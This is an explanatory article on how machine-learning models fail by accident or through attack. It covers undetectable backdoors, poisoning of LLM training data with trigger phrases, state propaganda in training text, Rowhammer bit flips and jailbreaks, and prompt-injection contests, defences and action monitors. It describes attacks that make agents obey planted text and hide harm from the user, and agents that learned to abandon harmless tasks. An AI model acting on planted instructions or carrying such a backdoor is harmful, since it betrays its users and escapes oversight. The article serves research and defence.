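Some planted backdoors have no natural equivalent because they work only with a secret key, whereas anyone might find and exploit a natural weakness. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how a company that trains a model for someone else could build in such a backdoor. The company controls the whole training process, rather than only some of the data, as in the earlier examples. With the key, it can slightly change any input so that the model misclassifies it.

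Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result, that for a large class of networks even someone who can see all the weights can hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap any test can achieve between its chance of flagging a backdoored model and its chance of flagging a clean one. If the distance were 0.001, a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean models would catch at most 1.1 per cent of backdoored ones, however much computing power it used.

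The key lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that produces almost the same response from the model. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody else can find such a pair in a reasonable time. An ordinary user is therefore extremely unlikely to trigger the backdoor by chance, so it fails the first test for a shared weakness. Testing the model for accidents won't reveal the backdoor, so the buyer has to rely on knowing who trained the model and how.

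### About 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that when an attacker poisons a language model's training data, the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control some fixed percentage, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. The paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

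The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. With some variations in the amount of clean text and three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour that the team chose because they could measure it without further training. They compared the models' replies to 300 prompts with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

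With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. In other experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, or made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

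The study's largest model is small by current standards, and its backdoors are simple. A backdoor that makes an agent steal files in certain situations might need many more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened.

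If a fixed number of examples is enough to teach a model a pattern, accidental patterns may also become more of a problem as training sets grow. Suppose an odd phrase appears in 1 document in 2 million, always before the same kind of text. A collection of 100 million documents contains about 50 such documents, and a collection of a billion contains about 500. If a model needs around 250 examples to learn the pattern, only a model trained on the larger collection will learn it. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and few natural patterns are as consistent as a phrase that is always followed by gibberish. An attacker can make every example consistent and choose a phrase so rare that no tester is likely to type it.

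### Propaganda written for people

Intent can be hard to classify even when the origin of the text is known. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, studied what happens when a government floods its country's media with official text, which AI companies then collect from the web. They say this is similar to data poisoning, except that it "does not necessarily require intent". The government wrote the text to influence people, and so far its effect on models has probably been unintended.

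In a widely used open collection of training text, 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

To test the effect, the team further trained Llama 2 on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, although this could have other causes, such as differences in what ordinary people write in the two languages.

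A company could not keep such text out of its data just by blocking official websites, because only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread across the web, where it was hard to tell a deliberate copy from an innocent one.

### The Pravda network

People disagree more sharply about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the chatbots repeated the stories in 33 per cent of their answers. NewsGuard concluded the network was targeting chatbots on purpose. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, had come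 to a similar view a month earlier and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

The evidence of intent is mostly indirect. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database, but The Decoder notes that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few human readers would make little sense. Other motives are possible, though. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an April 2025 study of four chatbots, mentions that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

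That study attributes the chatbots' answers to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources hardly cover. It collected 416 answers to 13 questions based on the network's claims. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one were replies to very specific questions, 14 to NewsGuard's own and 20 to similar ones. The study argues that successful grooming would have affected answers to all kinds of questions. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for counting some answers that repeated a claim only to dispute it.

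The narrowness of the questions is weaker evidence of an accident than it seems. Someone who wanted to mislead chatbots would have good reason to choose obscure topics, because they would have few reliable articles to compete with. The pattern the study found is therefore what one would expect from either an accidental gap or a deliberate attempt to exploit one.

Both sides also tend to confuse two ways a false article can get into an answer. It can be in the training data and change the model's weights, or the chatbot can find it in a web search while answering. A citation is evidence only of the web search. In that case, the failure is less like a backdoor than like the failure of the documentation chatbot that called itself a gerbil, where the search had no good passage to return and returned the closest one.

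Studies from 2026 have produced very different numbers. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. InternetUA describes a study in which the think tank Demos looked at claims from one Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used questions generated automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

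| Study | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, mostly narrow | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| GDI | Only on data voids | 256 | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |
| Demos | On one organisation's claims | 3,000 | About 1 in 6 supported or reinforced a claim |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives, and fewer on ordinary questions |

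These results conflict less than they seem, because the rate depends on how the researchers chose their questions and what they counted. GDI's 70 per cent includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 per cent. If 1 in 100 ordinary questions about Ukraine fell into a data void, and 70 per cent of the answers to those questions repeated a false claim, that would add only 0.7 percentage points to the overall rate. Most users would not notice, but a propagandist who knows where the voids are can concentrate on them.

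GDI asked chatbots whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a plain yes to a statement that there was no evidence. Claude repeated the Russian defence ministry's claim but added that it had found no independent confirmation. The only articles about the claimed capture were from the Russian side, and a chatbot that relies on them will make the same mistake whether their authors were writing for chatbots, people or their own superiors.

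Blocking the sites does not supply the missing information. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, which cut the number of answers that drew on them from 30 of 34 to 1. But the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 against 13, too few to show a difference). Warning users when a chatbot has found only one side's account would deal with both an accidental void and a planted story. So would reliable reporting on the missing topics, though a network that publishes millions of articles a year can probably invent new topics faster than journalists can cover them.

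## What happens when a model's stored numbers change by chance, and when someone changes them?

A model trained on clean data can still fail, because its weights are numbers in a computer's memory, and the hardware can change them. Memory stores each number as a string of bits, which are ones and zeros, and a bit flip changes a one to a zero or a zero to a one. A stray particle of radiation can flip a bit, and so can an attacker with a program running on the same computer. Whatever the cause, the model then computes with the new number. Most flips have no noticeable effect, but a few ruin the model, so an attacker who can choose which bit to flip can do far more damage than a random flip is likely to do.

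### How one flip changes a weight

Many models store their weights in a 16-bit format named FP16. The first bit gives the sign, the next five give an exponent e from 0 to 31, and the last ten give a fraction f from 0 to 1,023. Except at the two ends of the exponent's range, the value is

±2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1,024).

For a weight of 0.01, e is 8 and f is 287. In binary, 8 is 01000. If the first of those five bits flips, e becomes 24, and the weight grows by a factor of 2^16, or 65,536.

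| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 |
| Sign | −0.0100 |
| Exponent, first bit | 655 |
| Exponent, second bit | 0.00002 |
| Exponent, third bit | 0.16 |
| Exponent, last bit | 0.02 |
| Fraction, first bit | 0.0139 |
| Fraction, last bit | 0.00999 |

Only one of the 16 bits makes the weight wildly too large when flipped. A model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the results. With 1,000 inputs of about 1 and weights of about 0.01 with mixed signs, the total is typically around 0.3. If one weight becomes 655, it outweighs the other 999 combined, and the next layer receives a huge number that has little to do with the picture or question.

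Nearly all weights are smaller than 2, and their first exponent bit is 0, so flipping that bit makes them larger. The increase is even greater in 32-bit numbers, which have eight exponent bits. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one flip turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10^37. Developers often train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that also has eight exponent bits. Some finished models instead use 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent, so one flip can change a weight by at most half of its range.

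### Chips that compute wrongly

Radiation is now a minor cause of accidental errors in large data centres. Meta (2025) puts radiation-type bit flips at about one fault per million devices, and silent data corruption at about one per thousand. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong result without an error message, usually because of a defect in the silicon.

Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for 35 million GPU-hours. GPUs, or graphics processors, are the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The team found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single GPU would average one incident in about 220 years, but a job on 10,000 GPUs would average one every eight days. This agrees well with *Gemini* (2023), which reports that Google expected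 silent corruption to affect training on its own chips every week or two.

Other large training runs had similar trouble:

- Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).
- In a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs, 37 of 678 interruptions came from silent corruption or other numerical errors, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers.
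- Google repeated 0.25 per cent of the training steps for Gemini 2.5 because something looked wrong, and 6 per cent of those repeats confirmed a hardware error, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025). That is about 1 step in 6,700.

Silent corruption affects chips from more than one manufacturer. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the faults that Meta had to deal with when it added AMD chips to its fleet.

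Faulty chips are hard to find because they compute correctly most of the time. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because many of them go wrong only on particular data. When the team repeated the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

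These errors often change more than one bit. In Lei and colleagues' study, the correct result of one calculation was about −8.58 × 10^20, but one GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, sometimes a large positive number, and sometimes infinity. In the simulated GPU faults of *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most bit-flip errors changed more than one bit. Experiments that imitate accidents by flipping one random bit may therefore understate how severe accidents are.

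An error during training can spread, because thousands of GPUs keep combining their results. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) put faults into the training of small language models. Some faults behaved like harmless noise, while others caused sudden jumps in the loss or pushed the weights permanently off course. Exponents matter during training too. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from a fault in calculating the weight adjustments depends mostly on the exponents of the numbers involved, and much less on where in the model the fault happens.

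*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the loss can also look normal while the weights drift, so a company could release a slightly damaged model without knowing it. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. This happened by chance, but an attacker could hardly have sabotaged the model with fewer changes.

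In principle, someone who knew which numbers cause errors in a particular chip could deliberately feed it those numbers. They would first have to find the chip, which its owners struggle to do even with full access to the data centre.

### From disturbed memory to Rowhammer

Most working memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory regularly reads and rewrites every row of cells. Reading one row repeatedly can make the cells in nearby rows leak faster. If enough charge escapes before the next rewrite, a bit flips in a row that no program has accessed.

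Kim and colleagues described these "disturbance errors" in 2014, and *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) credits them with showing that repeatedly accessing memory is enough to flip bits. Ordinary programs seldom cause these errors, because a processor keeps the data it uses most in a separate, faster memory. An attacker can write a program that bypasses that faster memory, a technique known as Rowhammer. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory, only to run a program that reads its own memory nearby. The PaniCar team compared emergency lights to this attack.

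Newer memory is easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that the number of accesses needed fell from 139,000 in one generation of computer memory to about 10,000 in the next, and to 4,800 in a low-power type. Manufacturers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have found access patterns that get past them.

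### Random flips and chosen flips

Hong and colleagues measured how sensitive 19 image classifiers were to a single bit flip. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced the model's accuracy by more than a tenth. In most of the models, 40 to 50 per cent of the weights were vulnerable. For five models, they also recorded the direction of the harmful flips, and all 1.6 million went from 0 to 1.

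In VGG16, a classifier with 138 million 32-bit weights, flipping the first exponent bit seriously damaged the model for 42 per cent of the weights tested. A random flip has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting that bit, so its chance of doing serious damage is about 1.3 per cent. After about 53 independent random flips, there is an even chance that at least one has done serious damage.

The team then simulated Rowhammer, using records of how 12 real memory chips respond to it. An attacker who couldn't control which bits flipped, and so gained nothing from knowing the weights, still damaged VGG16 in an average of 15.6 out of 25 runs. Only six of the 300 runs crashed the program, so the model's owner might notice nothing except worse answers.

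When Hong and colleagues stored the weights of a small digit classifier as 8-bit whole numbers, the share of weights vulnerable to a single bit flip fell from 49 per cent to zero. But Rakin and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows the weights can damage such a model by choosing several flips that work together. Their program estimates which bit flip would increase the model's loss the most, using much the same calculation that finds adversarial examples. It flips that bit, then looks for the next one.

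Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with 8-bit weights, from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, the rate for guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than 1 per cent. There are about 10^94 ways to pick 13 bits from 93 million, and although many other sets would presumably work too, random flips are extremely unlikely to hit one. The 8-bit format therefore protects well against accidents and against attackers who can't choose which bits to flip, but poorly against attackers who can. Training the model to cope with chosen flips didn't help, because there were always other vulnerable bits.

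Large language models can also fail after a few chosen bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites *PrisonBreak* (Coalson and colleagues, 2025), a paper on jailbreaking these models with at most 25 flips. In one respect this is harder than ruining a classifier, because a jailbroken model is useful to an attacker only if it still answers well.

Random bit flips are much more likely to spoil a language model's answers than to remove its refusals. If 16-bit language models were as sensitive as VGG16, about 1 in 38 random flips would seriously damage them, regardless of their size. But VGG16 is an image classifier from the 2010s and may be a poor guide to language models. Many large language models use only some of their weights for each word, and a flip in an unused weight has no effect on that word.

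### Attacks on graphics processors

Until 2025, Rowhammer demonstrations had targeted ordinary computer memory, but most AI models run on GPUs with their own memory. *GPUHammer* reports the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available from cloud companies. The team flipped eight bits in the card's GDDR6 memory and used four of those flips against five ImageNet classifiers with FP16 weights.

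The attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak, but can influence which weight is stored in a weak cell. The team made up to 50 attempts per model, with a different weight in the weak cell each time. The table gives the lowest accuracy from those attempts for two of the four flips.

| Classifier | Before | After a flip in the first exponent bit | After a flip in the last fraction bit |
|---|---|---|---|
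| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

With the exponent flip, eight attempts were enough for the models to lose over 99 per cent of their accuracy on average. But the attacker had to share the card with the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. The team found no flips on an RTX 3080 laptop card or on the A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory.

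Later attacks aimed to take over the whole computer. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes attacks from April 2026 that alter the tables a GPU uses to keep track of its memory. One, GeForge, produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card. According to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*, most of the 25 GDDR6 cards the researchers tested were vulnerable, while cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory were not. Someone who controls the whole computer can rewrite the model's weights directly instead of depending on luck to flip the right bits.

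The attack in *GPUThor*, published in autumn 2026, caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with about 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on the A5000. It did not work on the newer GDDR6 cards that the team tried, or on GPUs with HBM, the type of memory in the server chips that train the largest models.

### What error-correcting memory can and can't do

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits computed from the data, which let it detect and repair some changes. The usual kind on these cards adds one byte to every 16 bytes of data. It corrects any single flipped bit in a block and detects any two. If three or more bits flip, it may "correct" the wrong bit and return bad data without reporting an error.

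This works very well when flips are rare. Suppose k flips land at random among N blocks. The expected number of blocks with two flips is about

k²/(2N).

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. With GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte, the expected number of double flips is about 2 in a million, and scattered flips from radiation would give a similarly small number. With the newer attack's 114,000 flips per gigabyte, it is about 97. That is roughly 7,000 times as many flips but about 50 million times as many double flips, because the expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips.

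*GPUThor* confirmed that this defeats ECC. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, and *GPUThor* estimates that a cloud provider would lose about 5.5 hours of service a day. ECC thus turns many attacks on integrity into attacks on availability. But the card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting a double flip, which on some computers was long enough for the attacker to take control. *GPUThor* also found a triple flip that ECC didn't report.

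The same attack can make a healthy card look defective. After nine uncorrectable errors in one bank (a section of its memory), the A6000 reports a fault that qualifies it for replacement under warranty. The attack caused that many errors within 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement, because the card's error record would look like that of a genuine breakdown.

ECC reduces the memory available for data by about 6.5 per cent, and it slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent in the GPUHammer tests. It is usually off by default on GPUs with GDDR memory. Nvidia recommends turning it on as the main defence against Rowhammer, and AMD's security notice *GPUHammer* points customers to the same feature on AMD's cards. ECC is still worth using because it stops GPUHammer and makes later attacks harder. Stronger codes could repair more flips at once but would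 use more memory and time.

ECC does very little about the silent corruption that affects large training runs. If a faulty chip calculates 2 + 2 as 5, the memory stores the 5 with a valid code. Zheng and colleagues note that ECC protected the memory in ByteDance's machines, and that the errors came from the computing circuits.

Companies therefore check the calculations directly. Lei and colleagues' system looks for suspicious results during training and repeats those calculations when a GPU would otherwise be idle, which slows training by 0.86 per cent. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat the latest training step when an update looks harmful. Repeating a calculation catches occasional chip errors, but it can miss a flipped bit in a stored weight, because the second calculation uses the same altered number and gives the same wrong answer. The operator has to compare the weights with a clean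 copy to catch such a flip, whether radiation or an attacker caused it.

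## Does a defence against attacks also prevent accidents, and the reverse?

Few defences work as well against accidents as against attacks. Training a model against attacks can prevent some accidents and cause others, and a model that makes fewer mistakes is not reliably harder to attack. Limits on what an agent may do come closest to preventing both attacks and accidents, but they depend on the user asking for the right thing.

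### Training image classifiers against attacks

Ordinary training minimizes a classifier's average loss on unchanged pictures. Adversarial training attacks the classifier at every step by searching for the small change to each picture that increases the loss most, then minimizes the average loss on the changed pictures.

Ford and colleagues checked whether adversarial training also prevents accidents, using a standard test with 15 kinds of damage to pictures, including noise, blur, fog, frost and pixelation, each at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved the average result and helped most with blur and noise. But under the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained network was only 55.3 per cent accurate, compared with 85.7 per cent for an ordinary network.

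Training against accidental failures had similar side effects. The team also trained an ImageNet classifier on images with random noise but no attacks. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the five levels of severity.

| Damage to the picture | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Blur, as if through textured glass | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% |
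| Changed brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% |
| Changed contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |

Training on noise also gave some protection against small deliberate changes, though less than adversarial training did. This fits the theory linking errors on noisy inputs to adversarial examples, which doesn't cover fog.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains the pattern by spatial frequency, which measures how quickly brightness and colour vary across a picture. Grain and fine texture have high frequencies, and a gradual change from a bright sky to dark ground has a low one. Both kinds of training make a network less sensitive to high frequencies, so it relies more on low ones. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect low frequencies, so they damage the information the network now depends on.

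Artificial fog only imitates the natural changes that can cause accidental failures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some of which used naturally different pictures, such as newly collected photographs and frames from videos. Models that resisted artificial changes, including attacks, often handled natural changes little or no better than other models. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but the gains were small.

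These experiments are old, and the classifiers were tiny by current standards. But developers also train language models against attacks, and some of the side effects are similar.

### Do more capable models resist attacks better?

A more capable agent should have fewer accidents because it misreads fewer labels and documents. If the same ability helped it recognise planted instructions, agents would also become more secure as models improved, without separate security work by developers.

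Two large public contests run by the security company Gray Swan provide evidence on this. In the first, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and over 60,000 attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a limited link between a model's resistance to attack and its size, ability or the computation it used while answering. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

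*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Participants had to plant text that made an agent do something harmful and conceal it from the user in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

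Across 13 models, the correlation between score on a difficult science exam and the success rate of attacks was −0.31, where −1 would mean that better scores always went with fewer successful attacks. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29, which is too wide a range to settle whether the two are linked. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. The link looks stronger among one company's models. Attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent on Haiku 4.5, the smallest.

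An exam score is also a poor measure of how often an agent makes mistakes in ordinary work. A better test would count both accidents and successful attacks for the same agents on the same tasks.

Studies that compare models of different sizes give mixed results too:

- *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested the Qwen-2.5 family. Among the models that did the ordinary task well, the success rate of attacks rose to 47.0 per cent for the model with 7 billion weights, then fell to 42.5 per cent for the one with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion weights did the ordinary task equally well, and attacks on it succeeded only 27.1 per cent of the time.
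- *INFUSE* (2026) found a success rate of 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5-Nano.
- *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small models followed planted text most often, at 4.2 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for large open models and 0.6 per cent for medium-sized and closed ones.

Low attack success rates can be misleading, because a model that can't do its task may also fail to follow the attacker's instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, many attacks in raw web pages failed only because the model broke down before producing usable output. In these cases an accidental failure prevented the attack, and a more capable version of the same model might be easier to exploit.

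Newer models often resist attacks better. When Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on other models, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. *RAISED* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-27B as having low attack success rates on two standard tests without any added defence. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates of about 3 to 4 per cent against GPT-5.6 models for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Direct attacks through chat worked about 0.05 per cent of the time on the one version for which it gives a figure.

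Much of this progress probably comes from training aimed at prompt injection rather than from general ability. Dziemian and colleagues think a company's training methods matter more than its models' capability. Willison (2026) also credits such training with making attacks much harder, but still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. He was discussing a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, but a more skilful attacker might still succeed.

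### When more training examples don't help

To train an agent against prompt injection, developers often use a second language model as an automated attacker. The attacker writes texts to plant in material the agent reads, and the developers keep the ones that hijack the agent. They then train the agent to finish the user's task even when it reads those texts. An attacker that finds more texts that hijack the agent would seem to provide better training.

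*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that training a model on texts from a more successful attack program may not protect it better against new attacks. The team ran two published attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent on 69 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working texts, while RL-Hammer hijacked it on 33 per cent and produced 4,282. The team then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on both copies. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's texts in 47.5 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 27.5 per cent for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

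Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that those percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the team had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave worse results in two of these three further comparisons and better results in one, each time by only one or two tasks. Both copies had been trained against attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that such training is worse than none.

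The team suspects that PISmith's texts were too alike. An attack program that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, can collect thousands of successes by rewording it. An agent trained on these texts practises mostly against a few tricks. To test this, He and colleagues built a program that earns an extra reward for successful attacks of a new kind. It produced the largest collection, with 8,299 texts, and the copy trained on it did best, with at most 20 per cent of the test tasks hijacked, so a large collection does no harm if it is varied.

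Training against attacks also made the agents worse at ordinary work. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 39 of 97 tasks that involved no attack. After it learned to imitate correct behaviour on RL-Hammer's texts, it completed only 15. Qwen3-4B's total fell from 60 to 48. The totals probably fell because the agents learned to give up when a document contained anything that sounded like a command, as many harmless documents do. Like the classifier that resisted attacks but failed on low-contrast pictures, these agents became more secure but more prone to accidents.

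The loss is avoidable. The full method from He and colleagues trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the material it has just read contains instructions and whether each tool call it plans serves the user's request. It also rewards or penalises individual words in the agent's output, so that the agent can learn which part of a long run went wrong. With this training, Llama completed 40 of the 97 ordinary tasks and Qwen 63, both slightly more than before. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the 40 test tasks, across the three models tested against them.

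The question about the user's request could also stop an agent from deleting the wrong file by mistake. But the team counted only completed tasks and successful attacks, so the number of harmful accidents the training prevents is unknown.

### Checking each action before it happens

A separate program can ask the same question of any agent without retraining it. DeAction, which Ning and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, holds back each action until it has checked it:

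1. A language model makes a quick check. If the action is clearly a normal step towards what the user asked for, the agent may go ahead.
2. Otherwise, the model makes a slower analysis. It looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the click or keystroke would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request.
3. If the action seems off task, DeAction tells the agent why, and the agent proposes another. It can do this up to three times.

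The checking model receives short written summaries of the earlier steps instead of all the old screenshots, which made it faster and more accurate.

In the shop database example, this check could prevent the deletion of the 4,000 real customers whether the agent had confused two labels or followed a planted note. The model would have to detect that the "tested" group didn't contain test data, and the same label or note could mislead it.

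Ning and colleagues tried DeAction with three agents. They tested it against attacks on 50 tasks where planted text had worked especially well in earlier research.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed despite an attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 44% → 76% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 82% → 84% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
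| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 48% → 60% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

By comparison, a written warning about planted instructions lowered the attack success rate on OpenCUA only from 32 to 24 per cent. The figures for ordinary tasks are less certain than those for attacks, because the scores without DeAction come from a public leaderboard and the team did not repeat those runs. The figures suggest that DeAction does little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, but small differences in either direction are weak evidence of a real effect.

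DeAction is better at catching attacks than accidents. On the team's collection of labelled actions, it caught 90 per cent of actions that followed planted instructions, 74 per cent of the agent's own harmful mistakes, and 68 per cent of merely irrelevant actions. Planted instructions are often visible on the screen, while the only sign of a mistake may be the poor choice itself.

Many of the mistakes in that collection were artificial, which might have made them easier to catch. DeAction caught 72.5 per cent of the agents' own off-task actions in the artificial runs and 66.5 per cent in the others, so the real figure for accidents may be a little lower than the headline one. The ordinary tasks were scored only on whether the agent completed them, so there is no test of how much accidental damage DeAction prevents in use.

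False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary use than in a test. In its most accurate version, DeAction caught 77 per cent of off-task actions, and 90 per cent of its alarms were correct. Given that 44 per cent of the actions in the collection were off task, it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of the rest. If only 1 action in 100 were off task, about nine alarms in ten would be false. A false alarm usually causes only a delay, since the agent can explain the action in a new proposal, but a person who had to review every alarm might soon stop reading them. On average, the checks took about 7 of the 28 seconds in each step.

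### Limits drawn from the user's request

Sapien, the system by Tiffany and colleagues that writes new limits for each task, does most of its checking with fixed rules. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a policy that sets out the sequences of tool calls the task may need. The model isn't given emails, web pages or other material from strangers, so planted text can't influence the policy. An ordinary program then compares every tool call with the policy and blocks any that don't fit.

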